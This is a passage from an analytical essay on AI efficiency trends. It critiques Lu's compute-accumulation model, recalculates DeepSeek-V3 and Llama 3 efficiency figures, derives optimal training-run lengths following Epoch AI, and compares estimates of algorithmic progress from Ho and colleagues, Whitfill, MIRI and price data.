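| Compute needed (multiples of C₀) | 3,086 | 456 | 63 | 12 |
| GPUs needed to finish in one year | 309 million | 46 million | 6.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Unfold in Time (years) | 3,085 | 455 | 62 | 11 |
| Baseline (years) | 20.1 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Turtle (years) | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Hare (years) | 5.7 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

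With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154, the 3,000 years shrink to 11. Finishing in one year would take 1.2 million GPUs, which would draw about 860 megawatts at 700 watts each. That would be expensive, but it would need far less power than the original 300 million GPUs, whose demand Lu compares to a continent's electricity supply. The scenarios therefore support Lu's conclusion that steady efficiency gains are a theoretical requirement for this amount of progress only if κ is very small.

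The order of the strategies changes too. Hare and Turtle finish almost together at κ = 0.063, the exponent in Lu's 2026 paper, but at κ = 0.154 Hare finishes nearly a year earlier. When the target needs only a modest increase in compute, Turtle's faster doublings have too little time to make up for a fleet one-fifteenth the size of Hare's. The trade-off formula from the original example still applies, though it is less accurate for short projects because F/r is no longer large.

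Lu's numbers also greatly exaggerate how much the predictions improve, because they leave out the floor. Lu's original target raises the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 51%. If the reference developer starts at 1.76 nats with an excess of 0.07, removing 32% of the excess lowers the total loss by about 0.02 nats, and the typical probability rises from 17.1% to 17.5%. A change this small could still matter in practice, because loss alone doesn't determine how useful a model is.

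### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3

Lu gives DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of the Turtle strategy and Llama 3 405B as one of the Hare strategy. He calculates that DeepSeek-V3 was about 17 times as efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100, while Meta used about 16,000 H100s. The two models also have very different designs.

Llama 3 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with many of its parameters in separate sub-networks called experts. For each token, it scores every expert, runs only those with the highest scores, and adds their weighted outputs to those of shared experts that always run. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. DeepSeek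 trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format.

Lu's measure divides logical compute by GPU hours. Logical compute is 6ND, where N counts all parameters, active or not. Lu puts training at 30.84 million GPU hours for Llama and 2.78 million for DeepSeek. Lu counts each of DeepSeek's H800 hours as 0.8 of an H100 hour, which reduces its total to 2.224 million, so Llama used 13.9 times as many adjusted hours.

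Lu mistakenly enters 2.0 trillion training tokens for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion. (Lu may have confused it with Llama 2, which had 1.8 trillion.) Lu also prints the two models' logical compute with the same power of ten, which makes DeepSeek's appear only 1.2 times Llama's. With 2.0 trillion tokens, Llama's logical compute is 4.86 × 10²⁴ operations and DeepSeek's is 5.96 × 10²⁵, a ratio of more than 12. The first mistake raises the result 7.8-fold and the second lowers it tenfold, so the published figure is a little below the corrected one.

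| Method of counting | DeepSeek-V3 (operations) | Llama 3 405B (operations) | DeepSeek's efficiency relative to Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu's printed result | same power of ten as Llama | same power of ten as DeepSeek | 17 |
| All parameters, 2.0 trillion tokens for Llama | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | 4.86 × 10²⁴ | 170 |
| All parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| Active parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

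Using the correct number of tokens raises Lu's ratio from 17 to 22. Counting only active parameters then lowers it to 1.2, because DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones. The remaining 20% advantage comes from the adjustment for the H800, without which the ratio is 0.96. If we also exclude the hours DeepSeek spent after the main training run, both developers got about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each chip.

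DeepSeek therefore saved GPU time mainly by doing about one-twelfth as many operations as Meta, at roughly the same speed per chip. It reports that its model is stronger than any other openly released one, especially in code and mathematics. If DeepSeek's and Meta's models are equally good, the compute-equivalent gain is 11 or 12. That figure reflects better data and training methods as well as sparsity. It relies on benchmark scores because the developers used different text and tokenisers, so the models' training losses are not directly comparable.

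### Which parameters count as compute

Lu has three reasons for counting every parameter. Parameters that are inactive for one token still give the model capacity it can use on others. Leaving them out would, in Lu's view, penalise sparse designs by making them look smaller. It would also confuse the size of the model with the efficiency of running it. If developers subtract each shortcut from the compute they report, the efficiency figure no longer includes it, and a record of compute over time no longer shows why progress required fewer resources.

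Lu restated this in 2026 with the dense model as a counterfactual reference. In Lu's account, engineers try to match the loss that a dense model in a uniform number format would have reached, while using less power and time. When they succeed, the compute in the scaling law should stay the same and the efficiency should rise.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training text, uses the opposite convention, though it takes no position on Lu's proposal. When it applies the 6ND rule to estimate training budgets for openly released mixture-of-experts models, it counts only active parameters. This gives an estimate of the operations the chips actually perform, which is needed to calculate time and energy.

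Lu's convention depends on the condition "when they succeed", so counting 671 billion parameters is justified only if DeepSeek-V3 reaches the loss of a dense model of that size trained on the same text. There is good reason to doubt that it does. Every parameter in a dense model helps to process each token and learns from it, while the average parameter in DeepSeek-V3 takes part in only 5.5% of the tokens, or about 0.8 trillion of the 14.8 trillion. Each expert has fewer examples to learn from, and the model can use only a small part of its capacity for each prediction.

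For 14.8 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.81 nats for a dense model with 671 billion parameters and 1.87 for one with 37 billion. A sparse model would probably fall between them. Lu's count is right if DeepSeek-V3 would reach 1.81 on Hoffmann's text, while a loss of 1.87 would mean that the extra experts contributed nothing. The formula also predicts 1.81 for Llama 3 405B, so DeepSeek-V3's strong benchmark results are a reason to think that counting only 37 billion parameters understates the model's effective size. However, better data could produce the same results, and the formula is an extrapolation here, since the largest models used to fit it had just over 16 billion parameters.

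One could avoid both extremes by using the size of the dense model that reaches the same loss. Lu considers such a measure, effective model size, and rejects it because it hides the full set of parameters. But the scaling law predicts loss, so its compute input should reflect the loss a model can reach. As an illustration, if DeepSeek-V3 were equivalent to a dense model with 150 billion parameters, its efficiency relative to Llama would be 4.9 using Lu's adjusted hours.

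Under Lu's count, efficiency can also rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose DeepSeek doubled the number of experts but still ran the same number for each token. Logical compute would nearly double while the chips did almost the same work, and the efficiency figure would rise from 22 to more than 40 even if the loss barely changed. The relative-loss equation would then predict a correspondingly lower loss, so an analyst who measures γ this way has to check that the loss has fallen.

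The comparison doesn't give a yearly rate either, because the difference between the models largely reflects two design choices that were open to developers at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts designs were already available when Meta trained Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose a dense design to keep training stable. Meta released its model in July 2024 and DeepSeek published its report in December, so treating the 22-fold difference as five months of progress would give a γ of more than 10. A developer who has already switched to a sparse design can't get the same gain by switching again.

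## When to start a training run if efficiency keeps improving

Lu assumes that developers start at once and benefit from each improvement as it arrives. A developer who buys chips for a single run must also decide when to buy them, which the relative-loss equation leaves out. Waiting brings faster chips for the same money, but leaves less time to use them before the model is due. In *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the best tradeoff. It limits how long a run is worth continuing, and the limit depends on how fast efficiency improves.

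### The best length for a run

Suppose a developer must finish a model by date T and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. If training starts at time S, the developer buys the chips on sale then and uses them until the deadline. Let H(S) be the number of operations a year that one dollar's worth of those chips performs. By the deadline, each dollar yields

F = H(S)·(T − S)

operations. Chips improve exponentially, so H(S) = H₀·e^(gS), where g is a continuous growth rate equal to γ ln 2. Differentiating with respect to the starting date gives

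dF/dS = H(S)·[g·(T − S) − 1],

which is zero when

T − S = 1/g.

Delaying the start by a short time d makes the chips faster by a fraction of about gd and shortens the run by a fraction d/(T − S). Delay therefore increases the total compute as long as the planned run is longer than 1/g. The best run length is 1/g, or about 1.44 times the doubling time, regardless of the deadline or budget. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the price-performance of GPUs doubles every 2.46 years, so g = 0.281 per year and the best run lasts 3.6 years.

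Missing the optimal run length does fairly little harm. A run of half the optimal length yields 82% of the maximum compute, and a run of twice the optimal length yields 74%. With κ = 0.154, the shorter run's 18% shortfall raises excess loss by only 3%.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) had arrived at the same run length, 1/g, by fixing the amount of work and looking for the earliest finish. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, 1/g is 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on current machines finishes about three months sooner if its owner waits a year and buys a faster computer. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months should start immediately, so for a fixed amount of work 1/g is the longest a run should take, not a length to aim for. *Simulations* (2012) applies the same calculation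 to a race against a competitor who waits for a faster machine, and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

### Software progress and rising budgets

Waiting can also bring better training methods and more money. If the developer fixes both at the start of the run, their growth rates add to that of the hardware. For software, Sevilla and colleagues used the 44-fold AlexNet gain over seven years, which gives g = 0.541. For budgets, they started from an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, or g = 1.31. They then subtracted the hardware rate to get g = 1.03 for spending.

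| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate g | Doublings a year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 0.41 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 0.822 | 1.19 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 1.89 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | 1.85 | 2.67 | 6.5 months |

A 2023 correction changed the figure for the last case, but some passages of the article still give 2.5 or 3 months. The budget rate is probably too high, because the subtraction counts any growth in run length as growth in spending. Sevilla and colleagues thought this effect was small, but Epoch AI later estimated that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Removing that growth would raise the figure for the last case to about 7.9 months.

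### Buying chips during the run

A developer whose budget is growing need not wait for the money. Training software regularly saves the state of the model, so a developer can stop the run, add chips and resume. Let I(t) be the total money available by time t, growing at the rate g_I, and let g_H be the hardware rate. The operations performed by the deadline are then

H(S)·I(S)·(T − S) + ∫ H(u)·I′(u)·(T − u) du,

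with the integral running from S to T. The first term comes from the chips bought at the start and the integral from those added later. (Epoch AI calls this hardware swapping, although in the formula the old chips keep running beside the new ones.) The derivative with respect to S is

H(S)·I(S)·[(g_H + g_I)·(T − S) − 1 − g_I·(T − S)].

The two g_I terms cancel, so the best run length is again 1/g_H, or 3.6 years. Money that arrives next month is no reason to delay, because it can buy chips then even if the run has already started. Money already in hand is still a reason to delay, because once spent it can't buy next year's better chips.

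This cancellation fails if training methods also improve. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add chips during the run but must keep the original method, which improves at the rate g_S for as long as the developer waits. Writing G for g_H + g_I and τ for T − S, the best length satisfies

g_H·τ·(1 + g_S/G) + (g_S·g_I/G²)·(e^(Gτ) − 1) = 1.

With the original growth rates, the best run length τ is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months without rising budgets. Rising budgets still shorten the best run because a later start gives a better method to every chip in it, including those bought after it starts, and a growing budget makes those chips a large share of the total. The reduction is much smaller than when the developer can't add chips during the run.

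### Fixed efficiency or a running total

In the basic model, a run's efficiency stays fixed at its starting level. Lu's model includes the compute from every later efficiency gain in the same running total, so a developer never has a reason to wait. Over a period of 1/g, a developer who continually replaces chips while keeping power constant performs e − 1, or about 1.72, times as many operations as one who keeps the original chips.

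The gap is wider if Lu's developer has already been computing for many years. The best-timed run on fixed chips then reaches 1/e, or 37%, of that developer's accumulated compute, so its excess loss is 17% higher with κ = 0.154. This raises the loss curve without changing its long-run slope, as training on only the last year's compute does. The comparison also favors Lu's developer because it omits the cost of new chips, which that developer must keep buying. Lu's constant budget covers only power.

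Runs that start from random parameters fit Epoch AI's version better. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes such a run on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The engineers tested changes on a series of smaller models, kept those that still helped as scale increased, and then trained the large model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens. They excluded text written by language models, so the new model did not inherit earlier models' training compute through its data either. They also fitted the design to the hardware, for example by narrowing the experts' inputs from 3,328 to 3,072 numbers because their communication software needs a multiple of 512. A half-trained model moved to different hardware may therefore run below the new hardware's full speed.

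Some parts of a training method can change during a run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The team changed the data mixture during the run and increased the number of tokens processed between updates. Unlike Microsoft's engineers, they also used synthetic text.

Continued training, hardware upgrades during a run and the reuse of an earlier model's parameters all fit Lu's running total better. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is an extreme case. It trained for 296 days by Epoch AI's count, while its developers repeatedly changed the network and the training settings. They then trained a new version from scratch with the final code. It needed about a fifth of the original training and won 98% of its games against the old version. The developers needed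 the lessons of the first run to write that code, but they no longer needed most of its computation. Lu's equation would count those lessons as higher efficiency, not as accumulated compute.

### The 2025 revision and actual run lengths

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation for hardware and software with newer estimates. It estimated that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and, based on past language models, that software improves threefold. The natural logarithms of these rates sum to 1.40, which gives a best training run length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out rising budgets because developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips during a run.

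According to the equation added in 2026, budgets should still have some effect on the best length for a training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for frontier runs grows 2.4-fold a year. Using that rate in the equation, with the 2025 figures for hardware and software, shortens the best length to about 7.4 months.

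Actual runs have mostly been much shorter. The table gives examples from Epoch AI's records, including all six recorded models that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Model | Published | Training compute (operations) | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
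| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Across all notable models, run length has grown 1.2-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of 1.4-fold a year and projects that runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The largest models in the table give little support for that projection. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for about as long. Few developers publish run lengths, and six models are too few to show whether the growth has stopped.

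A more recent pre-training run, by Microsoft, was shorter still. Its chips were productive 90% of the time, and the other 10% came to 51 hours, which implies that the run took about 510 hours, or three weeks. At that length, the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, which is plausible for this hardware.

If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted one year. These rates equal 2.3 and 1.7 doublings a year, so longer runs supplied about a quarter of the growth, somewhat less than the third that Epoch AI gives in its summary. Extrapolating past compute growth therefore assumes either that runs will keep getting longer or that something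 else will replace their contribution.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

The deadline model assumes that chips improve smoothly, but new generations arrive only every one or two years. A developer who plans a three-month run and delays it by a month will usually buy the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues expect the jumps between generations to change the best run length by a few months at most.

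A bigger problem is that the model assigns the full price of the chips to one run, though their owner can use them for the next model or rent them out. If a developer pays only for the hours a run uses, a thousand chips for ten days cost the same as a hundred chips for a hundred days. The developer can then start later without losing compute, so the best plan is to start as late as possible on as many chips as can work together efficiently. Sevilla and colleagues accept this for developers who rent a small share of a cloud provider's capacity. They defend the model for the largest runs, whose developers often own their hardware, but those developers can reuse chips too.

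Developers' past behaviour doesn't match the model either. Across 95 runs with known lengths and chips, the average GPU had been released about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the operations per dollar. Longer runs didn't use less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year, as they would have if developers were trading training time against better hardware. Operations per dollar rose strongly with run length, so most of these developers could have got more compute for their money by training longer. Some developers of open models also say they don't time their runs around hardware progress, because they can't predict it well enough.

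Sevilla and colleagues reply that developers need not plan this way for the model to hold. If many laboratories start at different times, the one whose training run is closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most compute. This argument holds only if the laboratories have similar budgets, since one with three times the money can use the most compute even if its run is badly timed.

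The formula is easier to defend as an upper limit on the length of a training run. Developers also want to release before their rivals, which gives them a reason to stop earlier than 1/g, so the limit can hold even if nobody tries to maximise compute per dollar. The data are compatible with most versions of that limit. Only OpenAI Five and DreamerV3, a game-playing system listed at 272 days, exceed 6.5 months, and no run in Epoch AI's list exceeds 10.2 months. But nearly all the other runs are so far below the limit that they hardly test it.

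The limit would also rise if efficiency gains slowed. If software progress were 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the best training length, given both hardware and software progress, would increase from 8.6 months to 17. Developers could then get twice the compute from the same chips by training for twice as long. This one-time gain would make up for some of the lost efficiency.

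## Efficiency as a trend in calendar time: estimates from past language models

Lu's equation and Epoch AI's formula for run length both take the growth rate of efficiency as an input. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this rate from past models by adding publication date to the scaling law. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year. Other estimates range from less than one doubling a year to almost six, largely because they measure different things.

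### Putting the date into the scaling law

Ho and colleagues start from Hoffmann's formula and let each parameter and each training token count for more in later years. If Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year, effective model size and effective data are

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀)).

The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how quickly developers learn to get more from a parameter and from a token. Substituting both into the scaling law gives

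L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−α·g_N·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β·g_D·(Y − Y₀)).

Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the efficiency-doubling rate is

γ = (g_N + g_D)/ln 2.

The fit estimates β and the product β·g_D, which describes how fast the data penalty shrinks from year to year. Dividing the product by β gives g_D. When β is small, even a small error in it can change g_D considerably. For example, estimating β as 0.04 instead of 0.05 raises g_D by a quarter.

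Ho and colleagues collected data on over 400 language models tested on Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text, or on one of two sets of Wikipedia articles. About 231 had a reported loss, date, parameter count and training-set size. Many papers report several similar models, so the main analysis kept at most three from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

The team compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the rest. The version they chose lets A and B differ between test sets but uses the same exponents and growth rates for all of them. It sets E, the loss floor, to zero because the data were insufficient to estimate it. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions in which the exponents change over time predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from the data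 whether better methods shift the loss curve or make it steeper.

The preferred version gave a median halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a γ of 1.43 doublings a year (0.84 to 2.67). A second calculation estimated that better methods take 8.6 months to lower the loss by as much as doubling the compute would.

The estimated doubling time changed when the paper appeared at NeurIPS later in 2024. Ho and colleagues give 6.1 months for their preferred version (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) and 7.5 months when they pool all versions (1.7 to 22.5), though the chart legend swaps the two medians. In a later review using updated data, Epoch AI keeps the central estimate of threefold a year but widens the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Efficiency doubles every 20 months at the bottom of that range and every two months at the top.

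Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but the other cutoffs from 2016 to 2020 showed only slight differences. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and the test had too little data to detect a modest speed-up or slowdown.

### How much of the progress came from compute

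Ho and colleagues extrapolate the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months would give a 7,400-fold gain, and one of 6.1 months would give about 210,000-fold. No comparison between models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warn against taking the estimate as proof that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one.

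Physical compute grew by an estimated factor of about a million over this period, or 19.9 doublings. The estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency is 14.4 doublings, so physical compute accounted for 58% of the doublings in effective compute.

A second approach divides the improvement in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, among its causes. Each factor's contribution depends on what else has already changed. Suppose more compute alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 40, better methods alone would cut it to 70, and the two together would cut it to 30. Compute contributes 60 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, while methods contribute 30 if they come first and 10 if they come second. The averages over both orders, which economists call Shapley values, are 50 points for compute and 20 for methods, so compute accounts for 71% of the improvement.

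By this measure, larger models and larger training sets account for 60–95% of the gains between pairs of well-known models. Better methods account for about 41% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the gain from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to faster growth in spending on compute, since the rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after the Transformer appeared. Better methods can therefore account for a small share of the gains even when γ is high.

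### A better method in Ho's model and in Lu's

In Ho's model, a better method multiplies all the compute in the next training run, whereas in Lu's integral it multiplies only the operations performed after it becomes available.

Suppose a developer with constant power has accumulated five years' worth of compute when it finds a method that doubles efficiency. One year later, Lu's running total is seven years' worth of compute at the old efficiency, instead of six. With κ = 0.154, this makes the excess loss 2.3% lower. If the developer instead trains a new model for that year, the run counts as two years' worth of effective compute in Ho's formula, instead of one, and the excess loss is 10% lower. If efficiency doubles steadily, the long-run decline in excess loss is the same under both formulas, so the difference matters mainly after sudden improvements.

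The two rates also cover different improvements. Lu's γ describes how efficiently a machine can do the work of a dense model. Cleaner training text lowers the loss without changing that work, so it raises Ho's γ but not Lu's. A chip that does the same computation with half the energy raises Lu's γ but not Ho's. An analyst can add the two rates to get total progress per joule after removing the overlap, which includes the efficiency gains from mixture-of-experts designs.

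### When better methods and larger runs go together

Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time. If the two had been perfectly correlated, a regression on past models could not separate their effects. Ho and colleagues list this correlation among the limits of their study. When they fitted the trend without Transformers, the central estimate was 8.8 months, close to the original, but the smaller sample gave so little information that the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

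*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises another objection, which a larger sample of the same kind would not resolve. Ho's formula treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled. But some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The formula has no variable for this hidden skill, so the fit wrongly attributes its effects to other variables.

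Whitfill works out the bias for a simplified law with only the data penalty. Let r be the true growth rate of data efficiency, g the growth rate of training sets, V the variance of log training-set size around its trend, and c its covariance with hidden skill. Rearranging Whitfill's result gives, for a large sample,

estimated r = (r + g)·V/(V + c) − g.

If more skilled developers also use more data, c is positive. The fit then attributes some of the effect of skill to data and underestimates progress. If more skilled developers use less data, c is negative and the fit overestimates progress.

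The formula also shows why the common upward trend increases the error. When nearly all the variation in training-set size follows the calendar, V is small, and even weak selection produces a large error. For example, with the invented values r = 0.45, g = 1 and c = −0.5, the estimate is 0.66 if V is 4 and 1.9 if V is 1.

c could plausibly be positive or negative. Firms with strong data engineering often have strong research teams, which would make c positive. But a firm whose methods already put it ahead of its rivals has less reason to pay for a huge training run, which would make c negative. In simulations with Ho's actual dates and training-set sizes, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between skill and data reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much skill varies, which Whitfill had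 to assume.

Whitfill roughly estimates the actual bias by comparing exponents. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, but near 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is a quantity divided by β, this suggests that their fit overstates the rate about ninefold. Dividing their γ by nine gives 0.16, or one doubling every six years.

That figure is probably much too pessimistic. Ho's preferred fit has no floor, and omitting the floor lowers fitted exponents even without selection, as it did in Kaplan's fit. Under Hoffmann's law, for example, a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens has a local exponent of 0.047 for total loss, though β is 0.28. Omitting the floor also shrinks the estimated yearly effect by the same proportion, so the error largely cancels in the ratio of the two. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor barely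 changed their halving times. Whitfill also calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

The objection still holds without that number, because nobody knows the size or even the sign of c. Anson Ho accepted it in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, describing it as potentially devastating for his own paper. To fix the problem, Whitfill prefers running experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, decides how much compute each method gets.

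### Estimates from images and benchmarks

The AlexNet study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave a γ of only 0.75 for image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the forerunner of Ho's method, fitting a scaling law with a time trend to results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which puts γ at 1.33.

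The losses in Ho's 2024 study say little about newer models, which developers compare mainly by their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. These tests go out of date within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(s·(M − Q)),

where M is the capability of the model, Q the difficulty of the benchmark, s how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%.

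They then related capability to training compute by

M = k·ln C + b,

in which b measures the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a training recipe. That choice avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because skill does not vary within a family. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year, and γ is about 2.6.

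The weak point is k, which is estimated from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. A low k raises the estimate both by attributing less of the rise in capability to compute, and so more to methods, and by making each unit of capability equivalent to more compute. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain. Across the families, the estimates and their intervals range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a ninefold gain.

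A simpler comparison supports the lower part of this range. The review for Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on the knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI uses the scores of other GPT models to convert this difference into compute, and estimates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Catching up with an existing model

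The highest estimates measure something different, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known level of performance falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) combines Epoch AI's compute figures with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it draws a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold saving a year, and a mean that gives more weight to scores with more data is about 60-fold.

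Individual slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with far less compute, and no method improved that much in a week. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depends on such models. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reduced the weighted mean to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold.

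A comparison within one developer's models gives a similar rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year.

Part of this gain depends on the earlier model already existing. A developer can train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT. Developers can't use distillation to reach a capability that no model yet has, so the catch-up rate is suited to estimating how fast capabilities spread. It would probably be much too high for forecasting the best available model.

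Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so they reach a given score with less training compute but more compute at use. MIRI counts the saving in training compute but not the extra compute at use. Its overall judgement is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The Epoch AI review, which tries to count all training compute, estimates tenfold a year, with an interval of 2 to 50.

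### What falling prices measure

Prices fall even faster. Lu cites the AI Index's figure of a 280-fold fall, which corresponds to a γ of about 4.1. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* collects several other estimates. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-, 40- and 900-fold per year at three levels of performance, and OpenAI has called 40-fold a reasonable estimate for the past few years.

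All these figures are prices per token, but a customer's total cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price per token falls tenfold while a model uses five times as many tokens to solve a problem, the cost of solving it only halves. Higher token use can even raise the total cost. The newer of the two Qwen models costs about as much per token as the older one, although it is much smaller, and it uses so many more tokens that answering the same questions costs more.

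Gundlach and colleagues took this into account in another 2025 paper, *The Price of Progress*, by measuring the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They found that it fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at open models, which many companies compete to host. After also adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

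*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this threefold rate with Ho's halving time of eight months and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three correspond to halving times of six to eight months. But Ho's figure describes the compute needed to train a model and Gundlach's the cost of running one, and developers can lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training. The agreement between the two figures is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

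| Source | What becomes cheaper | Published rate | γ (doublings a year) | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Training compute to match AlexNet | Halves every 16 months | 0.75 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a given ImageNet result | Halves every 9 months | 1.3 | 0.5–3.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Training compute for a given loss | Halves every 8.4 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.7 |
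| Ho and colleagues, 2024 conference paper | Training compute for a given loss | Halves every 6.1 months | 2.0 | 1.1–3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | 6× a year | 2.6 | 0–5.6 |
| Epoch AI review, 2026 | All training compute, by judgement | 10× a year | 3.3 | 1.0–5.6 |
| MIRI | Least training compute to match an earlier model | 16× to 60× a year | 4.0–5.9 | 1.0–7.6 |
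| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5× to 10× a year | 2.3–3.3 | not given |
| AI Index, cited by Lu | Price per token at GPT-3.5 level | 280× in two years | 4.1 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at three levels | 9×, 40× and 900× a year | 3.2, 5.3 and 9.8 | not given |

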